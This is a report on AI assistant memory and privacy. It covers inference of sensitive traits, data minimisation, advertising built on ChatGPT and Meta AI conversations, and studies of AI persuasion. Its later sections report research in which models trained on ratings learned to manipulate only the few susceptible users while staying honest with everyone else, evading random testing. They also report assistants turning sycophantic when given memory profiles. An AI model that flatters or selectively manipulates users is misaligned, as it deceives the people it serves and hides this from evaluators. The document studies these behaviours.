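With the instruction, three of the models almost never named the trait, but their replies still revealed it indirectly in 13 to 21 per cent of cases. An assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. For someone with insomnia, it might ask for blackout curtains and a room away from the lifts.

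Huang and colleagues also removed the name of the trait from the memory, which is the closest these experiments come to directly testing the deletion of a field. In one record, about a tax deduction, they removed "type 1 diabetes" but left the insulin and the glucose monitor. With the instruction in place, the guesses about GPT-6.1 Sol's replies were right 20.6 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 21.0 per cent with the original records.

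These rates are higher than a user should expect from a single email, because the researchers generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the trait. They also told the guessing model to look for private traits. A busy hotel clerk would not do this, but a company could easily run a similar model on every message it receives.

Some leaks came from attempts to be considerate, and many users would want the fridge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine, and check with the user before sending anything that could still reveal a sensitive trait.

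A series of replies may also reveal more about a user than a single one. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that an outsider could learn about a user from an assistant's choices over several ordinary requests, without seeing the stored profile.

### What rewording a question achieves

Users could try to give an assistant fewer clues about themselves. Dash and colleagues built a tool that turns a statement about the user into a general question. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

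The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. In ratings by GPT-4o, the new wording revealed less about the user's own actions in 94 per cent of cases for one version and all cases for the other. The researchers themselves judged that about nine in ten reworded questions still got an equally useful answer.

This result is weaker than it sounds because GPT-4o only picked the more private of two wordings, so a slight improvement counted as a success. The test also did not measure whether anyone could still infer the trait, and a person who asks how to quit cannabis quite possibly uses it.

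Testing one question at a time also fails to show a drawback of rewording that appears over many sessions. When Kaneko and colleagues anonymised everything a user wrote, the assistant lost nearly all the continuity it had gained from memory. Rewording seems most useful for an occasional sensitive question when the user does not want the assistant to remember the answer.

### Which inferences people accept

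People do not always mind a correct guess, though these experiments count every one as a loss of privacy. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences, with an average comfort of 4.0 out of 5, and reported much more interest than distress.

Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. Some objected to mistakes. One participant, whose profile presented a single request as a habit, wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." Others objected to accurate inferences, and participants thought 23 of the 166 they considered accurate were not useful for the system to know.

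The recipient mattered more than any other sharing factor the study measured. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, but 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act for the user. This fits contextual integrity, since people judged the same inference differently depending on where it went. However, the questions paired each recipient with its own purpose, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of the recipient from the effect of the purpose.

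The participants were mostly young, lived in the United States and knew a lot about AI. They also saw each inference and the messages behind it, which assistant users usually do not. Their curiosity is therefore weak evidence that people would accept the same inferences in a profile they cannot see.

Monteiro and colleagues argue that storing or sending less cannot fully control inference, because users struggle to predict what a model will conclude from their words. They propose letting people accept or reject an inference when the system makes it, correct it or let it expire later, and approve each outside recipient. That fits what participants wanted, though few people would have the patience to review hundreds of inferences.

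### When the purpose is to know the user

Data minimisation is a weak rule when the purpose is broad. An assistant needs a shop's name and perhaps a location to find out when it closes. But if the purpose is to know a user well enough to anticipate what they want, the assistant could use almost anything, including the size of a running belt.

Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, tried to make data minimisation measurable by tying the purpose of data collection to the quality of the service. A company would keep the smallest amount of data that gives results nearly as good as all the data would.

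In an experiment on about 2,500 people's film ratings, one common method predicted a person's ratings with a typical error of 0.915 when it used everything available about that person. The error rose to 0.963 with 15 ratings chosen at random and to 1.062 with only one. The system could therefore discard all but 15 of a person's ratings and its error would rise by only about 5 per cent.

That average hides differences between people, since someone with unusual tastes may need to give more ratings to get good recommendations. Biega and colleagues warn that the losses may be uneven across users. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) therefore proposes setting a quality target and letting the amount of data vary by user.

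Both proposals require someone to decide how much quality a service may lose. If a company says even 5 per cent is too much, 15 ratings are not enough. The company can also choose a measure of quality that favours keeping data. For example, memory looks close to essential on the continuity scale in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*.

The law might stop this earlier by rejecting the purpose itself. Biega and colleagues say that a phrase such as "improving user experience" is generally too vague for the GDPR, and they question whether "personalization" can be a legal purpose at all. Sam Altman's stated aim for ChatGPT's memory, getting to know someone over their life, seems no more precise. If a company had to name a narrower purpose, such as remembering dietary needs when suggesting recipes, the test of necessity would again limit what data it could use.

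Even a data set that passes the test may not be private. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) removed as much data as they could from several collections without making the resulting models much worse. For records of 11,162 bank customers, keeping under a fifth of the entries reduced accuracy by only 2 per cent.

They then tested how well an attacker could match the reduced records to the originals. For a collection of handwritten digits, the attacker could still match records almost perfectly after most methods had removed 80 per cent of the data. The bank records were better protected, though the risk did not always fall as the data shrank. The test was severe because the attacker had complete copies of the original records.

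Ganesh and colleagues also found that there may be no single set of necessary data. They reduced the bank records five separate times, removing three quarters of the entries each time, and no two of the sets shared more than about 26 per cent of their entries. A company can therefore choose among many sets that serve its purpose about equally well. When the researchers favoured less identifying data in the digits collection, they cut the risk of a match by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. The GDPR's wording about necessity does not require a company to favour such data.

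### Rules on use and on inferences

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that the law should regulate how organisations use data and the harm or risk that results. His reason is that the law gives extra protection to special-category data, but software can infer the same facts from ordinary data. Under such a rule, an assistant could use someone's request for a fridge when finding them a room, but an insurer could not use it to raise their premium.

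Relying on harm has drawbacks. Harm often appears late and is hard to prove, as with the sheriff's list in Pasco County. A list of forbidden data is also easier to follow, since a school can tell whether its form has a box for immigration status but may struggle to predict every harm. Rules on how data is used also won't stop someone who steals it.

A law can avoid some of these problems by banning particular uses of data. California's ban on using data from school products to advertise to pupils covers harmless facts as well as sensitive ones, and nobody has to prove that an advertisement hurt a child. Violations are hard to detect, though, because a company's internal use of data is less visible than a question on a form.

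Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed rules for inferences themselves in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). The rules would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that could invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. An organisation would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether its data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

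Such a rule might have helped in Wisconsin. The state would have had to justify using race in its dropout labels and disclose how often its warnings were wrong before a teacher saw a red label. Europe's ban on inferring emotions at school and at work is a stricter rule of the same kind.

The proposal is harder to apply to an assistant. A dropout model makes one kind of prediction, which its owner can test in advance, but a language model may draw a new inference in any reply without storing it. The proposal would work best for what a system stores, such as the note "user has insomnia", and for labels that it passes to others. It would do little about an unstored guess that affects only one answer.

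Challenging an inference can also reduce the user's privacy. Someone who tells a company "I don't have diabetes, I have coeliac disease" corrects one health record but creates another. People should be able to have a sensitive guess deleted without supplying the right answer, although the simulated refusals suggest that a model might infer something even from that request.

### What collecting less still achieves

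Data minimisation still limits what a thief can take, and it makes inference less certain when it removes enough of the evidence. In the diabetes example, an assistant that kept only the question about pasta would put the chance at 5 per cent instead of 80.

The 2026 experiments support removing the records that point to a sensitive fact, as well as the words that name it. In *InferPriv*, removing the word "diabetes" from the records barely helped, but an assistant with none of the three records had nothing that could reveal the illness. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering out sensitive memories before the assistant starts writing if the task does not need them, though they did not test this.

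Kaneko and colleagues tested a simpler limit, in runs with a different model playing the user. The assistant saw only the five earlier summaries most relevant to the user's latest message, instead of all of them. This cut the extra exposure caused by memory from 11 percentage points to 6 with one assistant model, and from 8 to 3 with another. Helpfulness fell by about 0.3 points out of 5 but stayed well above the level without memory. All the summaries were still in storage, so this limit would not have helped if they were stolen.

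## Advertising in ChatGPT and Meta AI: conversations used for a second purpose

Even if an assistant reads only a limited number of memories, the company behind it can still use them for something else. Since December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the advertisements and posts they see in its apps. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and it uses past chats to help choose some of them. As at Mount St. Mary's, an organisation can use data it already holds for a new purpose.

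### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads appear only on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. They usually appear below an answer, labeled as ads. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18, so Owen should not see any if his account gives his real age or the company's age prediction works.

Advertisers bid for advertising space, and OpenAI weighs each bid by how relevant the ad seems. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes this as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a hypothetical example of how such auctions usually work, an adult asks ChatGPT how to redecorate a bedroom, and two companies offer to pay for each click. ChatGPT has stored a memory that this person sleeps badly.

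| Advertiser | Bid per click | Clicks per 100 views, judged by this chat | Worth of 100 views | Clicks per 100 views, judged with memory | Worth of 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | $2.00 | 5 | $10.00 | 5 | $10.00 |
| Mattresses | $1.50 | 5 | $7.50 | 8 | $12.00 |

The memory changes the winner from the paint company to the mattress company. In a second-price auction the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, so using the memory would raise OpenAI's revenue per 100 views from about $7.50 to about $10, even if no advertiser ever read the memory.

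Users have several ways to limit this:

| Choice | What happens to advertisements | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off "Past chats and memory" | They depend more on the current chat | Nothing else |
| Turn off "Personalize ads" | They depend on the current chat and basics such as general location | Nothing else |
| Use a temporary chat | None appear in it | The chat adds nothing to memory |
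| Go ad-free on the Free plan | None | Some messages, and tools such as image generation |
| Subscribe to Plus or Pro | None | The subscription price |

A Go subscriber who wants the free version without advertisements has to leave Go first. Users can also delete the data OpenAI holds about their interests and the advertisements they have seen, and OpenAI removes that data within 30 days.

OpenAI's help page does not give the default for the first two settings, though its screenshot shows both switched on. According to the page, "personalized model responses" in the current chat can also affect personalised advertisements. A memory may therefore reach the advertising system even when a user leaves personalisation on but turns off past chats and memory for advertising. For example, if ChatGPT writes "since you sleep badly, choose a dark colour", the memory becomes part of the current chat,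 where the advertising system may be able to use it.

### Why reports about Europe conflict

Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats does not affect its advertisements, "at least not yet". On the same day, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's European policy expressly allows the use of past chats.

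Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), past chats can influence advertisements only where personalisation is available and the user has consented. In October, OpenAI's help page still said that personalised advertisements were "not initially available" in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The two are consistent because the policy describes what OpenAI may do, while the help page describes its practice. Past chats therefore did not influence advertisements in those places at that point, but they could later for users who consent.

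The same policy applies in the United Kingdom, so OpenAI needs consent there, but the help page does not list the country among those without personalised advertisements. Some British users who agreed may therefore already get advertisements based on their past chats.

Europeans who refuse personalisation get what the policy calls generic advertisements. OpenAI chooses these based on the current chat, location, time of day and device type. It does this without asking permission, relying on "legitimate interests", a GDPR legal ground that requires a company to weigh its interests against the user's. Cornelißen notes that this is OpenAI's own account of its legal position, not the finding of a regulator or court.

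Refusing personalisation seems fairly easy, since the user keeps the ordinary free service. That makes consent to it more convincing than the Swedish pupils' consent to cameras. Refusing all advertisements is harder, because the user must pay or accept a more limited service.

### Targeting people by email address and phone number

Advertisers can also bring their own data about people to ChatGPT. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*, tested the ad system for the news site 404 Media by buying two ads warning that OpenAI hires people to read users' chats. For one kind of targeting, Cox wrote "context hints", OpenAI's term for descriptions of the conversations where an ad should appear, such as those about privacy or current technology.

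For the other kind, an advertiser uploads a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers (codes attached to phones). OpenAI checks which entries belong to ChatGPT users, and the advertiser can then target those users. A shop could use the list to reach past customers or to avoid advertising to them.

In *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, Cox (2026) reports not uploading anyone's details. The test therefore shows that OpenAI offers this targeting to almost anyone, but not how accurately it matches people or how often advertisers use it.

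OpenAI replied that it deletes uploaded files after processing them, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to target a list. It also cannot see which individuals matched, according to the part of OpenAI's reply reported in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* (Dellinger, 2026) explains that this stops people from using the tool to find out whether somebody has a ChatGPT account.

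The minimum helps protect people from being singled out. But it applies to the list, and advertisers can also narrow their audience by place and topic, so the group that sees an advertisement may be much smaller than 25,000.

Such lists are common in online advertising, as Cox acknowledges, but a ChatGPT user would have trouble learning about them from OpenAI's help page. The page says that advertisements use information that "stays within ChatGPT" and mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" without explaining that these can include a person's phone number. OpenAI's European policy says the company could also receive records of purchases from advertisers.

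### Who sees the advertisements

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, examines who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the underlying research used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements, which were mostly for consumer goods.

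This does not necessarily mean that OpenAI seeks out poorer people, because simulated users with different incomes may ask about different things, and some topics attract more advertisers. Ninety-one accounts are also a small sample of a service with about a billion monthly users, and the advertising system was only months old.

But even if the system treated every free account alike, any loss of privacy from advertising would fall mainly on people with less money. People who can afford Plus see no advertisements, while those who cannot must accept them or use a more limited service.

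### What Meta does with conversations

Meta announced its change in October 2025 and began notifying people by email and in its apps on 7 October. The change took effect on 16 December. In Meta's example, someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking may see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. At launch, Meta used conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp only if the user had linked their WhatsApp account to their other Meta accounts.

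Meta gave people ten weeks' notice and let them adjust their general advertising preferences, but the only way to keep new conversations out of the system was to stop using Meta AI. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements. The list closely resembles the GDPR's special categories of data. But ordinary remarks can reveal the same facts, as the questions about pasta and juice revealed diabetes.

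OpenAI's rule about sensitive topics instead keeps advertisements away from conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. This limits where advertisements appear but not what they are based on. The person who sleeps badly would see no advertisement while discussing insomnia, but might see one for mattresses in the later chat about decorating.

Another of OpenAI's promises may limit this. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (May 2026 version) says the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. But a system could use a memory of bad sleep to rank a mattress advertisement without inferring anything new. A rule excluding such memories from advertising would be clearer.

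### The case for advertising

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI mainly argues that advertisements help pay for free and cheap access for hundreds of millions of people. This is a substantial benefit, particularly for those who could not afford a subscription. Anthropic has promised to keep advertisements out of Claude, so it has to find that money elsewhere.

The argument is stronger for having advertisements than for basing them on memory. A meal kit advertisement beside a request for recipes also brings in money, and it needs only the current chat. OpenAI began advertising in 31 European countries without personalisation, so it evidently considers that kind of advertising worth selling. Using past chats to choose advertisements may earn it more, but it has not published how much more, or how much free access the extra money pays for.

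OpenAI also says that advertisers never see chats or memories and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. But an advertiser can still infer something about a conversation from a click. If a lender asks to appear in conversations about debt, anyone who clicks its advertisement has probably been discussing debt. If that person then fills in a form on the lender's website, the lender can connect the topic with a name.

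*Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 popular chatbots and found that ordinary tracking code on 15 of their websites shared the web addresses or identifiers of conversations with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. Several also exposed users' names or email addresses. An identifier can help an outside company connect a conversation with a person, even though it doesn't contain the conversation's text.

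OpenAI's third argument is that advertisements do not affect answers. Separate systems choose the advertisements, and ChatGPT has no access to them unless the user shares one. Outsiders could partly test whether answers are affected by comparing plans with and without advertisements. Advertisers also supply the wording, so the advertisements are not sales pitches that the assistant has tailored to a user's profile, which might be more persuasive. But even perfect separation would protect only the answers, and the user's memories could still be used to choose advertisements.

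### Whether people who asked for help would expect this

Contextual integrity gives a more precise account of the complaint than saying that OpenAI "sells" chats. The subject, the sender, the information and the recipient, OpenAI, stay the same, but the terms on which the information is shared change. A person who described a divorce to get advice now also supplies information that can help OpenAI sell advertising.

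People probably expect some advertising in a free service. They are used to seeing it on search engines, so someone who asks ChatGPT to compare mattresses is unlikely to be surprised by a mattress advertisement underneath. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that members of a consumer panel mostly accepted advertisements in exchange for free access, but did not want companies to use or sell their personal data without permission. A consultancy's panel may not represent users in general, but its answers fit Monteiro and colleagues' finding that people were less comfortable with inferences going to advertisers.

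Using memory for advertising is harder to defend because the person may have written the words long before the assistant carried ads. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* noted that OpenAI had said it was not currently interested in putting advertisements in ChatGPT conversations. The campaign group advised readers to take that "with a pinch of salt". But someone who confided in ChatGPT that month may have relied on OpenAI's statement, and the company's help page does not exempt chats written before advertising began.

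OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its test had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users dismissed few advertisements, but the announcement did not include the figures. The result is weak evidence that people accept the use of their past chats, because users can object only to what they know about. Someone who sees an advertisement for mattresses can't tell from it whether it was based on a question they asked today or something personal they disclosed last year.

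A reasonable test is whether users could have guessed, when writing a message, how it would be used. Ads based on the current chat mostly pass this test for adults who know the service carries ads, at least when the topic is not sensitive. Ads based on what users confided in old chats mostly fail it, unless OpenAI asks first. Its European policy requires it to ask, so asking is evidently possible.

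### Dividing memory by purpose

One response is to build the limits into the memory itself. Miranda Bogen and Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, argue for this in *What AI "remembers" about you is privacy's next frontier* (2026). They worry that if an assistant stores everything it remembers together, a chat about food for a shopping list could later affect which health insurance it offers.

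Claude already keeps separate memories for separate projects, and OpenAI said when it launched ChatGPT Health that it would keep health information there apart from other chats. Bogen and Joshi call these useful beginnings but want finer controls. They think a system should be able to distinguish a single memory from a related one and from a whole category, such as health or work, and apply limits to each.

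They also want systems to record each memory's provenance, meaning its source, its date and the context in which the system created it. For an adult who sleeps badly, a record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Memory | Sleeps four hours a night |
| Source | Stated by the user in a chat about training, 12 January |
| Category | Health |
| Allowed use | Advice on exercise and rest |
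| Barred use | Advertising |

When the advertising system requests memories, the software checks the last two fields and withholds this one. Recording where each memory came from would also help with deletion, because if the user deleted the January chat, the software could find every memory that came from it. A user who disputes "likes Nirvana" could see that it came from a request for similar bands.

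Keeping the labels correct is the hard part, as the errors in Dash and colleagues' automatic labelling suggest. A memory such as "prefers to train in the afternoon" may also come from the sleep problem without mentioning it. The safest rule is for a new memory to inherit every restriction on the memories it is based on. But a summary of hundreds of chats would then inherit so many restrictions that the assistant could hardly use it, and the company would be tempted to relax them.

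For now, Bogen and Joshi prefer storing memories in structured databases rather than inside a model's parameters, because databases are easier to divide and inspect. This preference fits poorly with the change in ChatGPT's memory from separate notes to a synthesised summary.

### What happens when the company changes the rules

This kind of division can stop an engineer from connecting the advertising system to health memories by mistake, and can give an auditor something to check. But the company writes the labels and decides what they permit, so it can change "barred" to "allowed" for every user at once. Good labels could also make a new use easier, because they show where the health memories are.

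OpenAI's advertising rules have changed quickly. In February 2026 it promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", and by August it had introduced uploaded lists and targeting by location, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). The minimum of 25,000 may be one of those guardrails, but the targeting is still narrower than matching ads to topics. The company also began allowing some health and finance advertisers in August. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules since March.

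The European terms seem to have changed as well. In June, Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported that OpenAI would show advertisements only to people who had opted in, and would rely on consent instead of legitimate interests. The August policy requires consent only for personalised advertisements. Digiday may have read a rule about personalisation too broadly, but a user who relied on its report would have been wrong about the terms within three months.

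Under the August policy, OpenAI may announce changes by publishing a new version on the same page, unless the law requires another kind of notice. It may also transfer personal data to a successor in a sale or bankruptcy. A technical division would then remain only if the new owner chose to keep it.

Stronger limits take the decision away from the company. If a memory is stored only on the user's device, or encrypted so that only the user can unlock it, a new policy cannot give the advertising system access to it, though a software update that copies it elsewhere could. Deleting old memories works too, once all the copies are gone. The law can also forbid a use, as SOPIPA does for school products, and a company cannot lift that ban by changing its privacy policy.

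## Experiments on persuasion and flattery: what a profile adds

A company that stores what people tell its assistant could use that information to influence what they think and do, as well as to choose their advertisements. In 2017 Pearson, a large education publisher, tried a milder form of influence. It added motivational messages to MyLab Programming, software that colleges use to teach beginners to code, and measured whether students worked harder. Pearson did not need profiles for this, because the messages did not depend on who the student was.

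### Pearson's test on 9,298 students

*Pearson Tested 'Social-Psychological' Messages in Learning Software, With Mixed Results* (Herold, 2018) describes an experiment that Pearson ran at 165 American colleges and universities and whose results it presented in April 2018. Pearson randomly assigned colleges to different versions of the software. Some students saw messages about effort, such as "No one is born a great programmer." Others saw high estimates of the work ahead, such as "Some students tried this question 26 times!" Pearson did not ask the students or their colleges for consent, and Herold calls the students "unwitting".

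The messages seemed to backfire. Students who saw none attempted 212 problems, compared with 174 for those who saw the messages about effort and 156 for those who saw the high estimates. But students who saw the messages about effort finished more of the problems they started and more often solved problems they had first got wrong.

Kristen DiCerbo, a Pearson vice president, said that differences in how instructors used the software may have affected the results. This is plausible because Pearson assigned whole colleges rather than individual students. An instructor who sets twice as much homework affects the results for everyone in the class.

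Pearson described the test as product improvement. It said it had collected no identifiable information and that federal guidelines don't require consent for research on normal educational practice, according to Herold's *Pearson Tests Growth-Mindset Messages in Software* (2018). Like inBloom's supporters, the company argued that its conduct was legal when people were asking whether students would have agreed to it.

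Still, a company learns more from a change if it tests it. Reich (2018), in *Five Answers About EdTech Experiments*, notes that Khan Academy, an online learning provider, ran a similar experiment on more than 250,000 students in 2013. Reich wanted to encourage companies to share what they learn. Pearson's share price fell after it shared its findings, which gives other companies a reason not to share theirs.

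Pearson's paper concluded that such messages would probably need "more precise targeting of specific learners and at specific moments". A company would need profiles of learners to target messages this way.

### Manipulation, persuasion and helpful tailoring

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) draws on philosophy and information ethics to define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from rational thinking. In persuasion, one side argues openly for a position, and the other can judge it on its merits. Helpful tailoring adapts an answer to a goal the person already has.

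Owen's chatbot could use the note that he sleeps four hours a night in any of these ways. If it gives him shorter exercises in the evening, it is tailoring its help. If it explains that tired people remember less and suggests an earlier bedtime, it is persuading him. Suppose it waits until one in the morning to tell him that his classmates are getting ahead and offer him a paid revision course. If the company chose that time because tired people buy more, the chatbot is manipulating him.

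Shen and colleagues think targeting makes manipulation more troubling, but manipulation can also work without it. They also ask separately whether an influence is manipulative and whether it is wrong. For example, Pearson's message about 26 attempts was slightly manipulative because Pearson designed it to use anchoring, people's tendency to rely on the first figure they hear, and did not tell students this. This is true even though Pearson wanted them to persevere and presumably gave a true figure.

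### Whether personal details make an AI more persuasive

In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Half the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

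Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details had 81.2 per cent higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a human without such details. That means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4 per cent of the time when they were not equally persuasive. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the details than without them.

This comparison cannot show how much the details helped, because GPT-4 might have beaten people even without them. A better test is to compare GPT-4 with and without the details. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) attributes this to a calculation error. The details raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 per cent to a rise of 127.6 per cent. This means that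 GPT-4 with the details would be the more persuasive version about 60 per cent of the time, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 69 per cent.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a far larger sample. In total, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models that tried to change their mind on a political issue. The researchers personalised some conversations by giving the model the person's starting opinion and reasons for it. In others, they used models trained on such data, along with facts such as age and party.

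Personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, on a 100-point scale, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. The average conversation changed people's opinions by 9.4 points, so the models were persuasive with or without a profile.

### Why the two results can both be right

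After the correction, the results hardly conflict. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 of Salvi and colleagues' debates, so their estimate is consistent with personal details helping a lot, a little or not at all.

The models also differed in how much they could write. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the argument that suited the listener may have mattered a great deal. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. With that many claims, at least one would probably suit the listener even if the model knew nothing about that person. Neither study tested this explanation.

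Another possibility is that age and party are the wrong details. Matz, Teeny and colleagues' *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), with 1,788 participants, found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than other messages. Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no such advantage when GPT-4 used demographic facts, though they later agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that this was not conclusive.

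An assistant's memory may contain a person's goals and worries, which makes it more like a psychological profile than a list of demographic facts, so the small effects may not apply to assistants. However, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments had explained their opinions in their own words, and this extra information barely helped the models persuade them.

### What later experiments found

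Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments on political persuasion with language models. Opposing arguments moved people's attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but personalised messages did no better than a single generic one, according to PsyPost (2026).

In one experiment, tailoring made an assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the United Kingdom about an invented city that needed flood barriers. Participants read experts' advice on a budget, then talked to an assistant that argued against the advice. Every version of the assistant had the same arguments, but some versions explained them through the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

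With a neutral tone, this tailoring reduced the assistant's effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. A version that was both tailored and warm, with praise and emojis, was about as persuasive as the plain one. The assistant made the tailoring obvious by saying "Let me explain it based on your background in" and naming the field. People may have felt it was trying too hard, or the analogies may have distracted them from the arguments. Tailoring that people do not notice could have a different effect.

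Most people who had first accepted the experts' budget rejected it afterwards, whichever version of the assistant they used. The study was not designed to make either the experts or the assistant right, so rejecting the budget was not necessarily a worse decision. But the result shows how easily an assistant can outweigh experts on an unfamiliar subject, even when it has no information about the user.

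Yazan and colleagues also describe work by Lin and colleagues that shows how researchers can overestimate the effect of personalization. In three political experiments where every participant got personalized answers, personalization looked like the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment also included people who got ordinary answers, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage that had more to do with speed. AI moved political opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Deleting an assistant's memories would do little to weaken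 this kind of persuasion.

### What an average can hide

These experiments mostly report averages, which could hide a large effect on a few people. If personalization moved one person in 50 by 21.5 points and nobody else, the average would be 0.43 points, the same as in the largest study. There is no evidence that this happened, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to get good ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest.

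Some invented numbers show why. Out of 100 users, 98 give a good rating to honest answers and two give one only to flattery.

| What the model does | Good ratings |
|---|---|
| Flatters everyone | 2 |
| Is honest with everyone | 98 |
| Flatters only the two who reward it | 100 |

Training favours models that are dishonest only with susceptible users, although nobody asked for this behaviour. A tester who picked a user at random would see an honest model 98 times in 100. The models in the experiment had to recognise susceptible users from the conversation. A stored profile could make this easier, because it might record that a user is lonely or craves approval.

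Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. This helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often real products behave this way.

Later work suggests that real users reward flattery too. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that, in a study in *Science*, people rated flattering answers as higher quality and were more willing to use those models again. A company that trains on ratings therefore has to correct for this preference, which lowers its ratings somewhat.

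### How memory can make an assistant too agreeable

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Usually the user has just stated an opinion, and the assistant goes along with it. If the assistant has memory, the opinion may come from a conversation months earlier. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks, covers cases where an assistant relies on a stored belief or preference when it should rely on facts or newer information.

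For example, Owen says in January that energy drinks make up for lost sleep. The assistant corrects him, but the software saves "Believes energy drinks make up for lost sleep" without the correction. In May he asks how to revise late into the evening, and the assistant suggests an energy drink.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) suggests that writing such notes is a large part of the problem. The researchers generated conversations in which a user held a misconception, and tested five models with three memory systems. The models were more sycophantic with a memory system than when they read the earlier chat, and extracting memories contributed substantially to the increase. One likely reason is that the full chat still contains the assistant's replies. A company that keeps a short note and deletes the conversation stores less data, but the note may mislead the assistant more.

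*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested models with material from real users (38, according to CJR). The table shows how much more often the models agreed with users when given a memory profile or past conversations.

| Model | With a memory profile | With past conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% more | 12% more |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% more | 2% more |
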